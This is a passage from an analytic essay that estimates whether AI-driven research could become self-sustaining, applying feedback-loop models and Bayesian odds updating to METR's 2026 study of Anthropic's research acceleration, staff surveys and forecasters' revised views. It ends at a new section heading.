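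### Fifteen per cent against nine

Opus 4.8 scores sixteen points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding tool, Claude Code. Studies at that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, Anthropic's own staff reported a fourfold gain in a survey about another model, Claude Mythos Preview. If productivity rose fourfold over sixteen points, the gain per point was

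$$4^{1/16} - 1 \approx 9\%.$$

This puts the strength of the loop at about 0.56, so it would need to be 1.8 times stronger to sustain itself. The shortfall looks larger in total productivity. If each point had raised productivity by 15%, sixteen points would have made the engineers more than nine times as productive, compared with the four times they reported.

Even the 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and they add that research speeds up by less than people's work does, because experiments also use computing power. They found the loop too weak to sustain itself even with the generous figure they chose.

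But 9% is also an average over more than a year. A gain of 4% per point over the first eight points and 14% over the last eight would produce the same fourfold total, and the loop would now be close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues cite two signs that the loop is getting stronger. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and coding agents' share of OpenAI's research computing grew a hundredfold in six months. If their figures are right, progress probably isn't accelerating by itself today, but the figures don't rule out that it will be in two years.

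### Why Naam finds a much larger gap

The futurist Ramez Naam wrote in September 2026 that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. That corresponds to a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, compared with Cunningham and colleagues' 0.56.

The two estimates conflict less than they seem to. Cunningham and colleagues use a generous productivity figure, so their estimate of the gap, 1.8, is closer to a minimum than to a best guess. With less generous inputs, their formula gives a gap as large as Naam's.

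| Change to the inputs | Strength of the loop | Times too weak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| AI doubled productivity instead of quadrupling it | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| AI quadrupled only people's productivity, and people supply a third of research effort | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| Both of these changes | 0.09 | 11 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year instead of threefold | 0.21 | 4.8 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 1.18 | Strong enough |

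None of these inputs is extreme. Twofold is the top of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey, and researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, according to a 2024 estimate. The last two rows use the lowest and highest estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

Naam's arguments support the lower figures. He points out that on OpenAI's internal research tasks, models reached 80% success without human help only on tasks that would take a person about fifteen minutes. If AI still needs that much help, applying the researchers' own estimate of their speed-up to all research seems too optimistic. He also argues that improving AI faces diminishing returns at every step, which would continue even if AI did all the research.

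The last row favours advocates, because with tenfold algorithmic progress even the reported productivity gains would put the loop above one. But research effort may also have grown faster than threefold, which would partly explain such fast progress and make the return to research lower than the table assumes.

According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of it took more research spending than the last. They also estimated a model of the feedback loop and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. Whether the loop is too weak to sustain itself depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. They get harder to find in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration too, since effort has to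 triple every year to keep progress steady, but the return to research is still 1.

### What a loop below one still does

A loop that can't sustain itself may still make AI progress much faster. Suppose people keep adding staff and chips at a steady rate. If the loop has a constant strength $s$ below one, the growth of algorithmic efficiency eventually settles at

$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

times the rate it would have had without AI's help. At 0.56, progress would be about 2.3 times as fast. Naam's range gives 1.1 to 1.25 times.

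So a large speed-up at one company wouldn't prove that its progress had become self-sustaining. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's later estimate that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI's help. A loop of 0.56 could produce this speed-up, and a weaker loop could produce it for a while after a sudden increase in research effort. Burtsev makes the general point that progress can be rapid without a self-amplifying loop, and that a loop that has only just crossed the threshold may amplify too slowly for anyone to notice.

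He also shows that a whole industry can cross the threshold even if no single company does. To take invented numbers, suppose each of two laboratories has a loop of strength 0.6 and also gets a feedback of 0.5 from the other's improvements, through published papers, shared tools and people changing jobs. Their combined loop has a strength of 1.1, which is above the threshold. A calculation based on one company's productivity may leave out the feedback between companies.

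A forecaster can turn these estimates into probabilities. Suppose her central estimate is 0.56 and she is 80% sure that the true value is within a factor of three of it. If her uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, she should put the chance that the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself at about 25%. If she starts from 0.14, the middle of Naam's range, with the same uncertainty, she should put the chance at about 1%. Both probabilities describe AI research today. To forecast an explosion, she also needs a view on how the loop will change as AI does more of the work.

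### If AI did all the research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered that case in their 2025 report for Forethought. They imagined a system that could do all of AI development, from choosing research questions and designing experiments to building and testing the new AI.

Such a system simplifies the calculation. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort then grows in step with efficiency, so the second and third factors multiply to one, and the loop sustains itself if the return to research is above one. It therefore matters a lot whether Eth and Davidson are right that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. Forethought measures that effort by the number of human researchers in the field.

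Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate of the same ratio is exactly 1, so small changes in the data could change the answer. The result depends more on what is counted as research effort. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples every year while staff doubles. If only staff are counted, the return to research is 1.6. If chips for experiments, growing 3.3-fold a year, supply half of the effort, the return falls to about 1.2. If AI then takes over the researchers' half but the number of chips stays fixed, a 1% increase in the AI workforce raises research effort by only about 0.5%, rather than the 1% it would if researchers were the only input. The strength of the loop is then about 0.6.

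So Eth and Davidson's conclusion depends heavily on how much AI research needs experiments that software improvements can't supply. Their comparison gives advocates a good reason to think the return to research may be high enough for the feedback loop to sustain itself, but it doesn't settle the question.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the response of effort to capability another way. They multiply the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers by a number that measures how far improving AI can substitute for running more of it. Older data puts that number between 0.15 and 0.3. The loop's strength would be about 1.0 to 2.0 if all research spending went on AI researchers, and about 0.3 to 0.65 if a third did. The companies haven't published the share, which is one reason outsiders know so little about the loop. The figures suggest that full automation could bring the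 loop above the threshold even though today's loop is below it, but some of the spending would probably still have to go on experiments.

### Experiments, data and judgement

In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing power for experiments and other work outside its final training runs. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to estimate how well additional researchers could make up for a shortage of this computing power. They used changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power, reasoning that if one can replace the other, companies will use more of whichever becomes cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

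Nobody knows whether experiments must grow along with the models they are meant to improve, which makes the calculation harder. If small experiments reliably show what will work in a large model, many AI researchers can share the same computers. But research gets more expensive with each generation of AI if only experiments near full size are informative.

The table uses a standard economic formula. It assumes that labour supplies a third of research effort at the start, and that the labour force then grows while computing power stays fixed.

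| How well labour replaces computing power | Research effort with 10 times the labour | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Well (elasticity of substitution 2) | 3.0 times | 126 times |
| Moderately (1) | 2.2 times | 10 times |
| Poorly (0.5) | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |

A tenfold increase in labour gives fairly similar results in all three cases, but with a thousandfold increase the results differ by a factor of more than eighty. Historical data comes from a period in which companies added staff and chips together, so it provides little evidence about what would happen if labour alone grew enormously. Eth and Davidson may be right about past returns to research but wrong about a world with millions of AI researchers and no additional chips.

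Better algorithms may also need larger training runs to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others showing that much past algorithmic progress helped large models more than small ones. If computing power stopped growing, new algorithms might add less and less capability. But researchers may have found that kind of algorithm because they expected to have more computing power and looked for ways to use it. AI researchers with a fixed supply could look for algorithms that make better use of small runs.

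Training data is easier to produce for some tasks than for others. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can write large numbers of mathematics problems and keep those whose answers are correct, because checking an answer is easier than finding it. This gives developers good training material for mathematics and coding. It works less well for tasks where nobody can easily check the answer, such as deciding which research direction will still look sensible in a year.

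That kind of judgement may be the part of research that AI takes over last. In an experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, METR had AI agents speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars, while human contributors kept finding more at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence about AI research in general. But it fits the prediction in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that adding computing power and agents leads to more repetition and waste.

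Naam similarly argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running more agents in parallel solves many problems faster but adds much less to the difficulty of the problems they can solve, and that the gains sometimes stop altogether. Noahpinion summarizes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's opposing view that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI has recently become very good, where a persistent solver can get far by applying known techniques in many places. If Patel is right, AI may need little research taste to make a great deal of progress. METR also reported no clear bottlenecks at Anthropic, but the company redacted that analysis, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

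More capable AI can also earn more money, which pays for more chips and data, and these make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues' larger model adds the strength of this economic loop to that of the research loop, so a research loop of 0.56 would need another 0.44 from the economic loop to reach 1. But the economic loop is slower, since people have to build the factories, power stations and data centres. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least twenty data-centre projects in the United States.

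### Narrow gains and temporary spurts

Even if algorithmic efficiency accelerated by itself, the acceleration might stay narrow, because AI research can speed up without AI gaining the broad capability that matters to the rest of the economy. AI could become excellent at optimizing code and proving theorems while remaining mediocre at running a company or learning an unfamiliar job. Anyone who predicts explosive self-improvement in the strong sense must therefore expect the gains to spread, for instance through a narrow system discovering how to learn efficiently from very few examples. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a spillover possible but think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term.

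The choice of measure can hide this difference. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of the average time a system works before making a mistake. If that time goes to infinity, the system has only become 100% reliable at the tasks in the test. He warns that METR's "time horizon", a measure of the length of tasks an AI can complete, behaves somewhat like this. It could rise without limit while the AI still lacked creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

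A real acceleration can also stop because part of the work can't be sped up. If training an AI requires two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, training can never become more than twice as efficient. Making that process ten times as efficient already makes training 1.8 times as efficient. But while the gains last, the loop may look strong enough to sustain itself.

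Cunningham and colleagues think such spurts are likely, because AI helps most with work that is easy to check. Some of that work also has little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can at most double in speed. Such a spurt would be evidence that the loop can exceed one, which some skeptics doubt, but very weak evidence that it can stay above one through a thousandfold gain.

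### How long each turn takes

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, as if every small discovery immediately made the AI researchers better. In practice, somebody has to design, train and test an improved AI before it can help develop the next one. Ord calls the time for one turn of this loop the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can become infinite at a finite date.

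Suppose the first turn takes six months and each later one half as long as the last, as with the ever faster machines in the discussion of Good's argument. The total is

$$6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + \cdots = 12 \text{ months},$$

so infinitely many turns fit into one year. If capability keeps growing without bound from turn to turn, it becomes infinite at the end of that year, even if every turn adds only a fixed amount.

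If no turn can take less than a month, the turns last 6, 3, 1.5, 1, 1, 1 months and so on. There is then no date at which everything becomes infinite, because only finitely many turns fit into any finite period and each one adds a finite amount. Ord proves that this holds however large the gains per turn are.

It isn't enough for each turn to be shorter than the last, either. If the $n$th turn takes $6/n$ months, the first five last 6, 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.2 months. The length of a turn shrinks towards zero, but the total still grows without limit. About thirty turns fit into the first two years, and no finite period contains infinitely many.

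Ord thinks generation times almost certainly can't shrink below some minimum. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines may take decades, and a better method for the main stage of training takes months. AI can rewrite the software that surrounds a model in seconds, but he expects those gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. He pictures progress speeding up as machines replace people in the loop, then continuing at a fast but steady percentage rate, and finally levelling off.

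This is a strong argument against infinite growth, but few advocates' arguments depend on infinite growth. If each turn makes AI 50% more capable, the example with a one-month floor fits sixteen turns into the first two years, and AI ends up about 660 times as capable as at the start. With a six-month floor, only four turns fit, and AI ends up about five times as capable. Skeptics who cite slow experiments and long training runs therefore have to show that the floor is high.

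Burtsev finds the same kind of speed limit in his model. When his ratio for the strength of the loop is above one, a small extra improvement can multiply by at most that ratio in each development cycle, however much research a company does. With a ratio of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the improvement can grow at most 2.25-fold per year. To go faster, a company has to shorten the cycle or strengthen the feedback.

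For the same reason, a measured elasticity isn't conclusive. Ord points out that an elasticity above one over some range is evidence for an explosion, and one below it is evidence against, but the elasticity may change as AI improves. If capability grew 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and growth rates kept rising in this way, capability would still be finite on every date, even though the growth would look like the approach to a singularity. He suggests governments could require the leading companies to report how long their development cycles take, especially the main stages of training.

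## Revising the estimate on evidence from AI laboratories

Ord's proposal would give outsiders regular figures on how quickly the self-improvement loop runs. For now, they depend on what AI companies publish or let visitors see, and people argue about how much each new figure should change anyone's mind.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 60% gives odds of 1.5, and a credence of 5% gives odds of about 0.053. Bayes' rule is a theorem about how evidence should change these odds:

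$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if the claim is true})}{P(\text{evidence if the claim is false})}.$$

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if an explosion is coming, divided by its probability if one isn't. Suppose the ratio is three. An advocate at 60% should multiply her odds of 1.5 by three and get 4.5, which is a credence of 82%. A skeptic at 5% should rise to 14%. If the ratio is only 1.2, the advocate should move to 64% and the skeptic to 6%.

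The skeptic can therefore agree that the evidence favours the advocate and still think an explosion unlikely. He would need three independent pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 3, to rise above 50%, and the same evidence would bring the advocate to 98%.

People often agree on what a laboratory measured but disagree on the ratio. Suppose a company announces that AI has doubled the pace of its research. The advocate and the skeptic both think there was a 60% chance of hearing this by now if an explosion is coming. The advocate thinks that otherwise AI would have made little difference to research, so she gives the announcement a 20% chance in that case, and her ratio is 3. The skeptic expects AI to be a very useful research tool even if no explosion ever comes, so he gives the announcement a 50% chance in that case, and his ratio is 1.2. Both views allow for a speed-up that happens once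 and then levels off, so a single speed-up does little to settle the matter.

The skeptic can honestly say 50% only if he would have said the same before the announcement. People can easily decide afterwards that they expected it, so forecasts they wrote down in advance are especially valuable.

Evidence about one condition also shifts the odds of the whole claim by less than its ratio. In the earlier chain of five conditions, the skeptic gave a 20% chance that AI progress would accelerate by itself once AI does much of the research. Evidence with a ratio of 3 on that condition raises the 20% to 43%. His probability for the whole claim rises only from 0.9% to 2%, because he still gives a 10% chance that the acceleration would take AI far past people. The advocate's rises from 52% to 57%.

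### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its conclusions on 5 November. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, METR saw test scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcounts, spending on AI agents and the amount of code Anthropic's staff produced. It also held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

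METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. From all the evidence it saw, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

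In the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz grants that someone who looked only at public models could see one large step, at the Mythos model, and otherwise no change in pace.

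METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with other sets of tests, and with some models left out. Rodriguez reports that almost every version still gave about twice the old rate. A quirk of the statistics is therefore an unlikely explanation, but these checks would not reveal a bias that all the tests share.

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, though it called the number very uncertain. Staff mostly used Claude as an assistant and rarely left it to make research contributions alone. One researcher said that people had found promising directions because they could give Claude ten ideas and see which ones worked. The timing also suggests that AI contributed, since the line steepens around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. But METR thought that other causes probably contributed heavily to the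 acceleration of late 2025, so we can't infer from the timing how much of it AI caused.

Even a loop too weak to sustain itself could produce these figures. If the pace of progress doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. A loop with a constant strength of 0.44 would produce that speedup. The true strength could be higher, because AI was already helping somewhat before October 2025 and because a loop takes time to have its full effect. A self-sustaining loop would also pass through a stage at which progress was 1.8 times as fast.

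### Evidence that the public cannot see

METR gave Anthropic a report of about a hundred pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Their agreement let METR publish its conclusions freely and disclose that they depended on hidden material, and METR did both. It acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted this criticism in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much.

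A reader who can't see the evidence can allow for the chance that METR misread it. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that METR interpreted it correctly. In that case, METR would report a doubling with a probability of 60% if an explosion is coming and 20% if it isn't. If METR misread the evidence, suppose it would report a doubling 40% of the time either way. The overall probabilities of a reported doubling are then 54% and 26%, so the ratio between them falls from 3 to about 2.1. The skeptic's estimate then rises from 5% to about 10%, instead of 14%.

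Whether 70% is fair depends on METR's competence and independence. Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Its team disagreed about the findings. Its conclusion was also unwelcome for Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving quickly. Neither motive seems strong enough to justify dismissing the finding, and METR said that the hidden evidence had made it take the doubling more seriously.

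### Other explanations for the steeper line

Ord read the test scores differently. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he puts the underlying pace of improvement at only about 1.4 times the old one.

Suppose the old rate was 10 points a year and the scores rose 19 points in the past year. Anthropic may now be improving at 19 points a year, or it may be improving at 14 and have had a single jump of 5. Both explanations fit the past year equally well, but the first implies a rise of 19 points next year and the second a rise of 14. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the main part of the evidence that Anthropic let the public see. That is a fair answer, but it means that outsiders can't check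 whether the rest of the evidence answers Ord's objection.

An earlier episode supports Ord's caution. The Mythos Preview model's scores jumped so much that *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* was written about the jump. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for the gains it had identified and said it could confidently attribute them to human research, without significant help from the AI available at the time. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought AI was making researchers more productive, but probably not by enough to explain Mythos. Like the Olympiad gold medals, a jump that people produced is only weak evidence that AI improves itself.

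METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training, the most obvious alternative cause. Anthropic uses more computing power every year, but it also did so before October 2025. If training compute had tripled every year throughout, that growth would have contributed to both the old rate and the new one, and could not explain the difference between them.

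METR had expected not to find a doubling. According to its explanation, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, diminishing returns and the dependence on computing power would make a marked acceleration surprising unless some other input had grown remarkably. AI's own research labour could be that input, which is partly why METR attributed so much of the acceleration to it.

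But running AI researchers also takes computing power. If Anthropic spent far more on AI agents in 2026 than in 2025, part of the speed-up that METR attributes to AI came from the extra spending. That part would not be self-sustaining, and it would fit Garicano and Imas's finding that each unit of progress takes more research spending than the last. METR had data on this spending, and a published figure would help to show how much of the speed-up would remain under a fixed budget.

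The old rate could also be misleading, because doubling it is less impressive if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. The company's speed-up looks smaller when compared with other companies' models. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models may have been less tuned to the tests than its rivals' were. The economist Karthik Tadepalli ran a partial check with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but the check convinced him. It makes a statistical illusion less likely but doesn't identify the cause of the speed-up.

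### Asking the staff

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR measured. In informal polls in October, those who used the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about twelve times as productive. A few months earlier, their estimate for Mythos 5 had been half as high. METR called the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up employees does not speed up the company by the same factor.

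METR had already criticized such surveys in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (May 2026). The review concerned Anthropic's February risk report, whose evidence included a survey of sixteen people about the Claude Opus 4.6 model. METR recommended a larger sample, different framing and more finely graded answers, and asked for other kinds of evidence that would give earlier warning.

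The sixteen people reported productivity gains from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. If only one of them said 700%, leaving that person out would lower the mean to about 115%. In the same month, Amodei said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that coding models gave a total speed-up of perhaps 15% to 20%. Amodei and his staff may have been answering different questions, since faster coding speeds up only part of a researcher's work.

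Later questions were even harder to interpret. Todd describes a survey in which one of eighteen researchers thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four more gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. Nobody had thought this possible for Opus 4.6. But Anthropic suspected that the numbers would fall if it discussed the question further with the respondents.

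People also misjudge their own speed. METR (2026) notes in its May survey of AI use that participants in its early-2025 study overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent on tasks by 40 percentage points on average. With an error of that size, someone who thinks AI saved 20% of her time may have lost 20%. METR adds that surveys have tended to show larger gains than field experiments, though it can't tell how much of the difference comes from exaggeration.

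A controlled experiment would be better, but it has become hard to run. METR (2026) reported in February that more and more developers refused to join its new trial because they did not want to work without AI. Those who benefit most from AI may be the most likely to refuse, so the trial probably understates the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and it could not measure time reliably when developers ran several agents at once. It thought developers had probably become faster since early 2025, but did not consider the new data reliable enough to estimate by how much.

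Another way to estimate how much AI raises researchers' productivity is to count the code they produce. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argues this implies that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive, if each line is as good and as concise as before, though he warns that others at METR disagree (Kwa 2026). In a simple model where coding supplies a third of research output in the standard economic formula, eight times as much code multiplies output by $8^{1/3} = 2$. If AI takes twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold, which multiplies output by only about 1.6.

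Staff would probably have reported large gains whether or not an explosion was coming, so the likelihood ratio of any one survey is close to 1. A rising series of answers to the same question is somewhat better evidence. But between February and October the staff's estimates went from a median of two to an average of twelve, while METR estimated the company's pace at about twice the old rate. A forecaster who put the staff's numbers into the feedback-loop formula would get a far stronger loop than METR's results suggest.

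### Anthropic's own measures

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads. According to Rodriguez, the share of research work that Claude did from start to finish, with people supervising, rose from almost none in early 2026 to about a quarter by August. In its September post on the index, Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings.

Benjamin Todd has extended this trend, and Mowshowitz quotes him as expecting Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and to be near full automation by the end of that year. If the share was 1% in February and 26% in August, growth in a straight line would bring it to 51% by February 2027, while an S-curve, the usual shape when something new replaces something old, would bring it to about 92%. Both projections are too fast if the remaining tasks are much harder than those already automated, which they may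 be. The index also measures who does the work, so it could reach 100% while the pace of progress stayed the same.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader set of measures, because test scores may not reflect how much work AI does in a company. One is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, rather than to people. This share should rise if AI is replacing researchers, and it is harder to inflate than an opinion about who led a project. The paper also proposes tracking whether AI speeds up safety work as much as capability work, and whether people can still oversee research as it accelerates.

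Anthropic has committed to additional precautions once AI accelerates its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its August risk report, the company said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, which is below this threshold. For the Opus 5.5 model in September, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. METR, using the company's private numbers, estimated 1.97. That is below two, but the uncertainty is so large that the difference is meaningless. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's broader complaint that the public version of the risk report understated the acceleration overall.

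Ajeya Cotra of METR then said that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its line already, and Anthropic soon agreed. Rodriguez reports that the company says so in its latest filing for its stock-market launch, citing both the present pace and what it expects from its next models. It was still evaluating the implications.

METR's study, the index, the staff polls and the filing overlap as evidence, because they describe the same company in the same months and partly come from the same people and data. Three independent pieces of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 each would multiply the odds by eight, taking the skeptic from 5% to 30%. If all three repeat the same information, the odds only double, and he should stop at about 10%. The filing adds some evidence, since Anthropic knows more than outsiders about its next models, but METR's conclusions already included most of its content.

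### Work that is harder to mark

All the estimates of Anthropic's pace rely heavily on tasks whose answers are easy to check, which METR lists among the reasons it may have overstated the acceleration. According to its *Notes*, METR found in March 2026 that maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a well-known benchmark's tests. A rising score may therefore represent less useful work than it seems to.

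Naam makes the same point with data from inside OpenAI and Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay. The length of the tasks that OpenAI's models complete with 80% success in the company's real research grew much more slowly from June to October than implied by METR's trend or by *AI 2027*, an AI Futures Project forecast in which AI takes over its own development within a few years. Naam thinks the gap between such forecasts and real work is widening every month.

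Naam's essay contradicts METR's finding less than its title suggests. Naam used little data from Anthropic, because the company had not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, and METR looked only at Anthropic. Naam asks how long a messy task AI can finish alone, while METR asks how quickly a company using AI improves its models' performance on clearly specified tasks. Both could be right if AI is an excellent assistant but a poor independent researcher, which is roughly how Anthropic's staff described it to METR. Naam's evidence counts most against an explosion soon, because the loop can run at machine speed only if AI does long stretches of research unsupervised. It counts much less against an explosion some time this century.

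Tests can also understate progress. METR observed that AI's mathematics scores had not begun rising much faster even as AI was starting to solve famous open problems. Counting discoveries would avoid this problem, and in August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records from cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had accelerated discovery in those fields. But such counts also rise when more effort goes into searching. A surge in discovered security flaws, for example, might come from companies pointing thousands of AI agents at old code for the first time, and could end when no flaws were left to find in that code.

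In April 2026, Epoch AI tested for acceleration across the industry using four measures, including its own index and METR's time horizon. It found a clear acceleration in several of them, seemingly starting in 2024, when companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It warned that most of the evidence concerns programming and mathematics, and that tasks whose answers are harder to verify may not have sped up as much.

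People invented reasoning models, so the acceleration of 2024 is close to what both sides would expect and should hardly change either side's view. Its date matters for METR's study because the main comparison period began in March 2024, and so includes the time when the whole industry was already speeding up. Anthropic then became faster again. Two accelerations in two years should surprise a skeptic a little more than one, especially if AI caused most of the second. But a skeptic can reasonably expect new methods to arrive now and then, each raising the pace for a while.

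### Who changed their minds

Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk at Redwood Research, had forecast that AI would speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Advance forecasts like this help to estimate a likelihood ratio. After METR's report, he said that he had been seriously wrong and called it a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years. In an earlier Redwood Research post, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he had put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise that to about 16%.

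Greenblatt's surprise doesn't show how much a different skeptic should revise their estimate. He thought AI was unlikely to double the pace of progress this year, so he had to give up a specific view of how much AI helps researchers. Another skeptic might already have expected AI to double the pace once, after which ideas would become too hard to find for it to double again. The evidence confirms the first of those predictions but doesn't test the second.

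Shlegeris now gives about a one in three chance that AI companies will build superintelligence within a year. That figure alone does not show how strong he found the evidence. The evidence multiplied his odds by 3 if he started at 14%, but by only 1.2 if he started at 29%. Most of METR's staff on the project also came to believe in the doubling, but they revised their estimate of Anthropic's present pace, which is several steps away from a probability of an explosion.

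Mowshowitz, who was already alarmed, made only minor changes to his estimate. He thought the companies' earlier statements had pointed to the same conclusion, and that anyone making a major revision must have made a mistake earlier. That is too harsh, because a careful forecaster can have good reasons to give a result a low probability and still see it happen. But he is right that people who already expected the result should barely change their estimates. Naam instead urged forecasters to revise towards slower progress, citing the OpenAI and Google data.

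*AI 2027* predicted that research would reach roughly twice its normal speed in early 2027, and Anthropic reached that speed a few months sooner. It also predicted that AI would by now manage much longer real tasks than OpenAI's models can. Anyone who treats the scenario as a single theory should count the first result as support and the second as a failure. Together, the results fit a world in which AI speeds up research a good deal before it can do research alone, which could lead to either an explosion or a long plateau.

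### Results that would move both sides

The next measurement of Anthropic's pace could be more informative than the first, because a loop below the threshold levels off while a loop above it keeps speeding up. METR thinks there are signs that the speed-up is increasing. It saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it was not confident about this, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

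Suppose a skeptic thinks there is a 5% chance of an explosion within five years, and an advocate thinks there is a 60% chance. They agree on how likely each of three results would be if METR returned a year later. These likelihoods are invented for illustration.

| Pace after a year, compared with the old rate | Probability if an explosion is coming | Probability if it isn't | Skeptic moves from 5% to | Advocate moves from 60% to |
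|---|---|---|---|---|
| About twice, or less | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.7% | 33% |
| About three times | 0.3 | 0.3 | 5% | 60% |
| Four times or more | 0.5 | 0.1 | 21% | 88% |

The skeptic should expect the first result with a probability of 58% and the last with a probability of 12%. Weighted by the probabilities of the three results, his possible future credences average 5%, which is his current credence. The advocate's likewise average her current 60%. So anyone who is sure that next year's evidence will raise their credence should raise it now.

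The table assumes that Anthropic's inputs grow as they did before. If the company reached four times the old pace by spending ten times as much on AI agents, the skeptic would find the result much less surprising, and the ratio of 5 in the last row would be too high. The ratio would be higher than 5 if the pace quadrupled on a fixed budget and the gains also appeared in work that cannot be checked automatically.

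## Comparing the confidence with that in other contested ideas

METR's measurements cover one company and a little over two years. In 2011, long before such figures existed, Alexander Kruel argued that persuasive essays about AI were not enough to act on, and compared them with the evidence for other dangers. His comparison is a good way to judge how confident to be, because people have had longer to learn what justifies confidence in other fields.

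### Kruel's challenge

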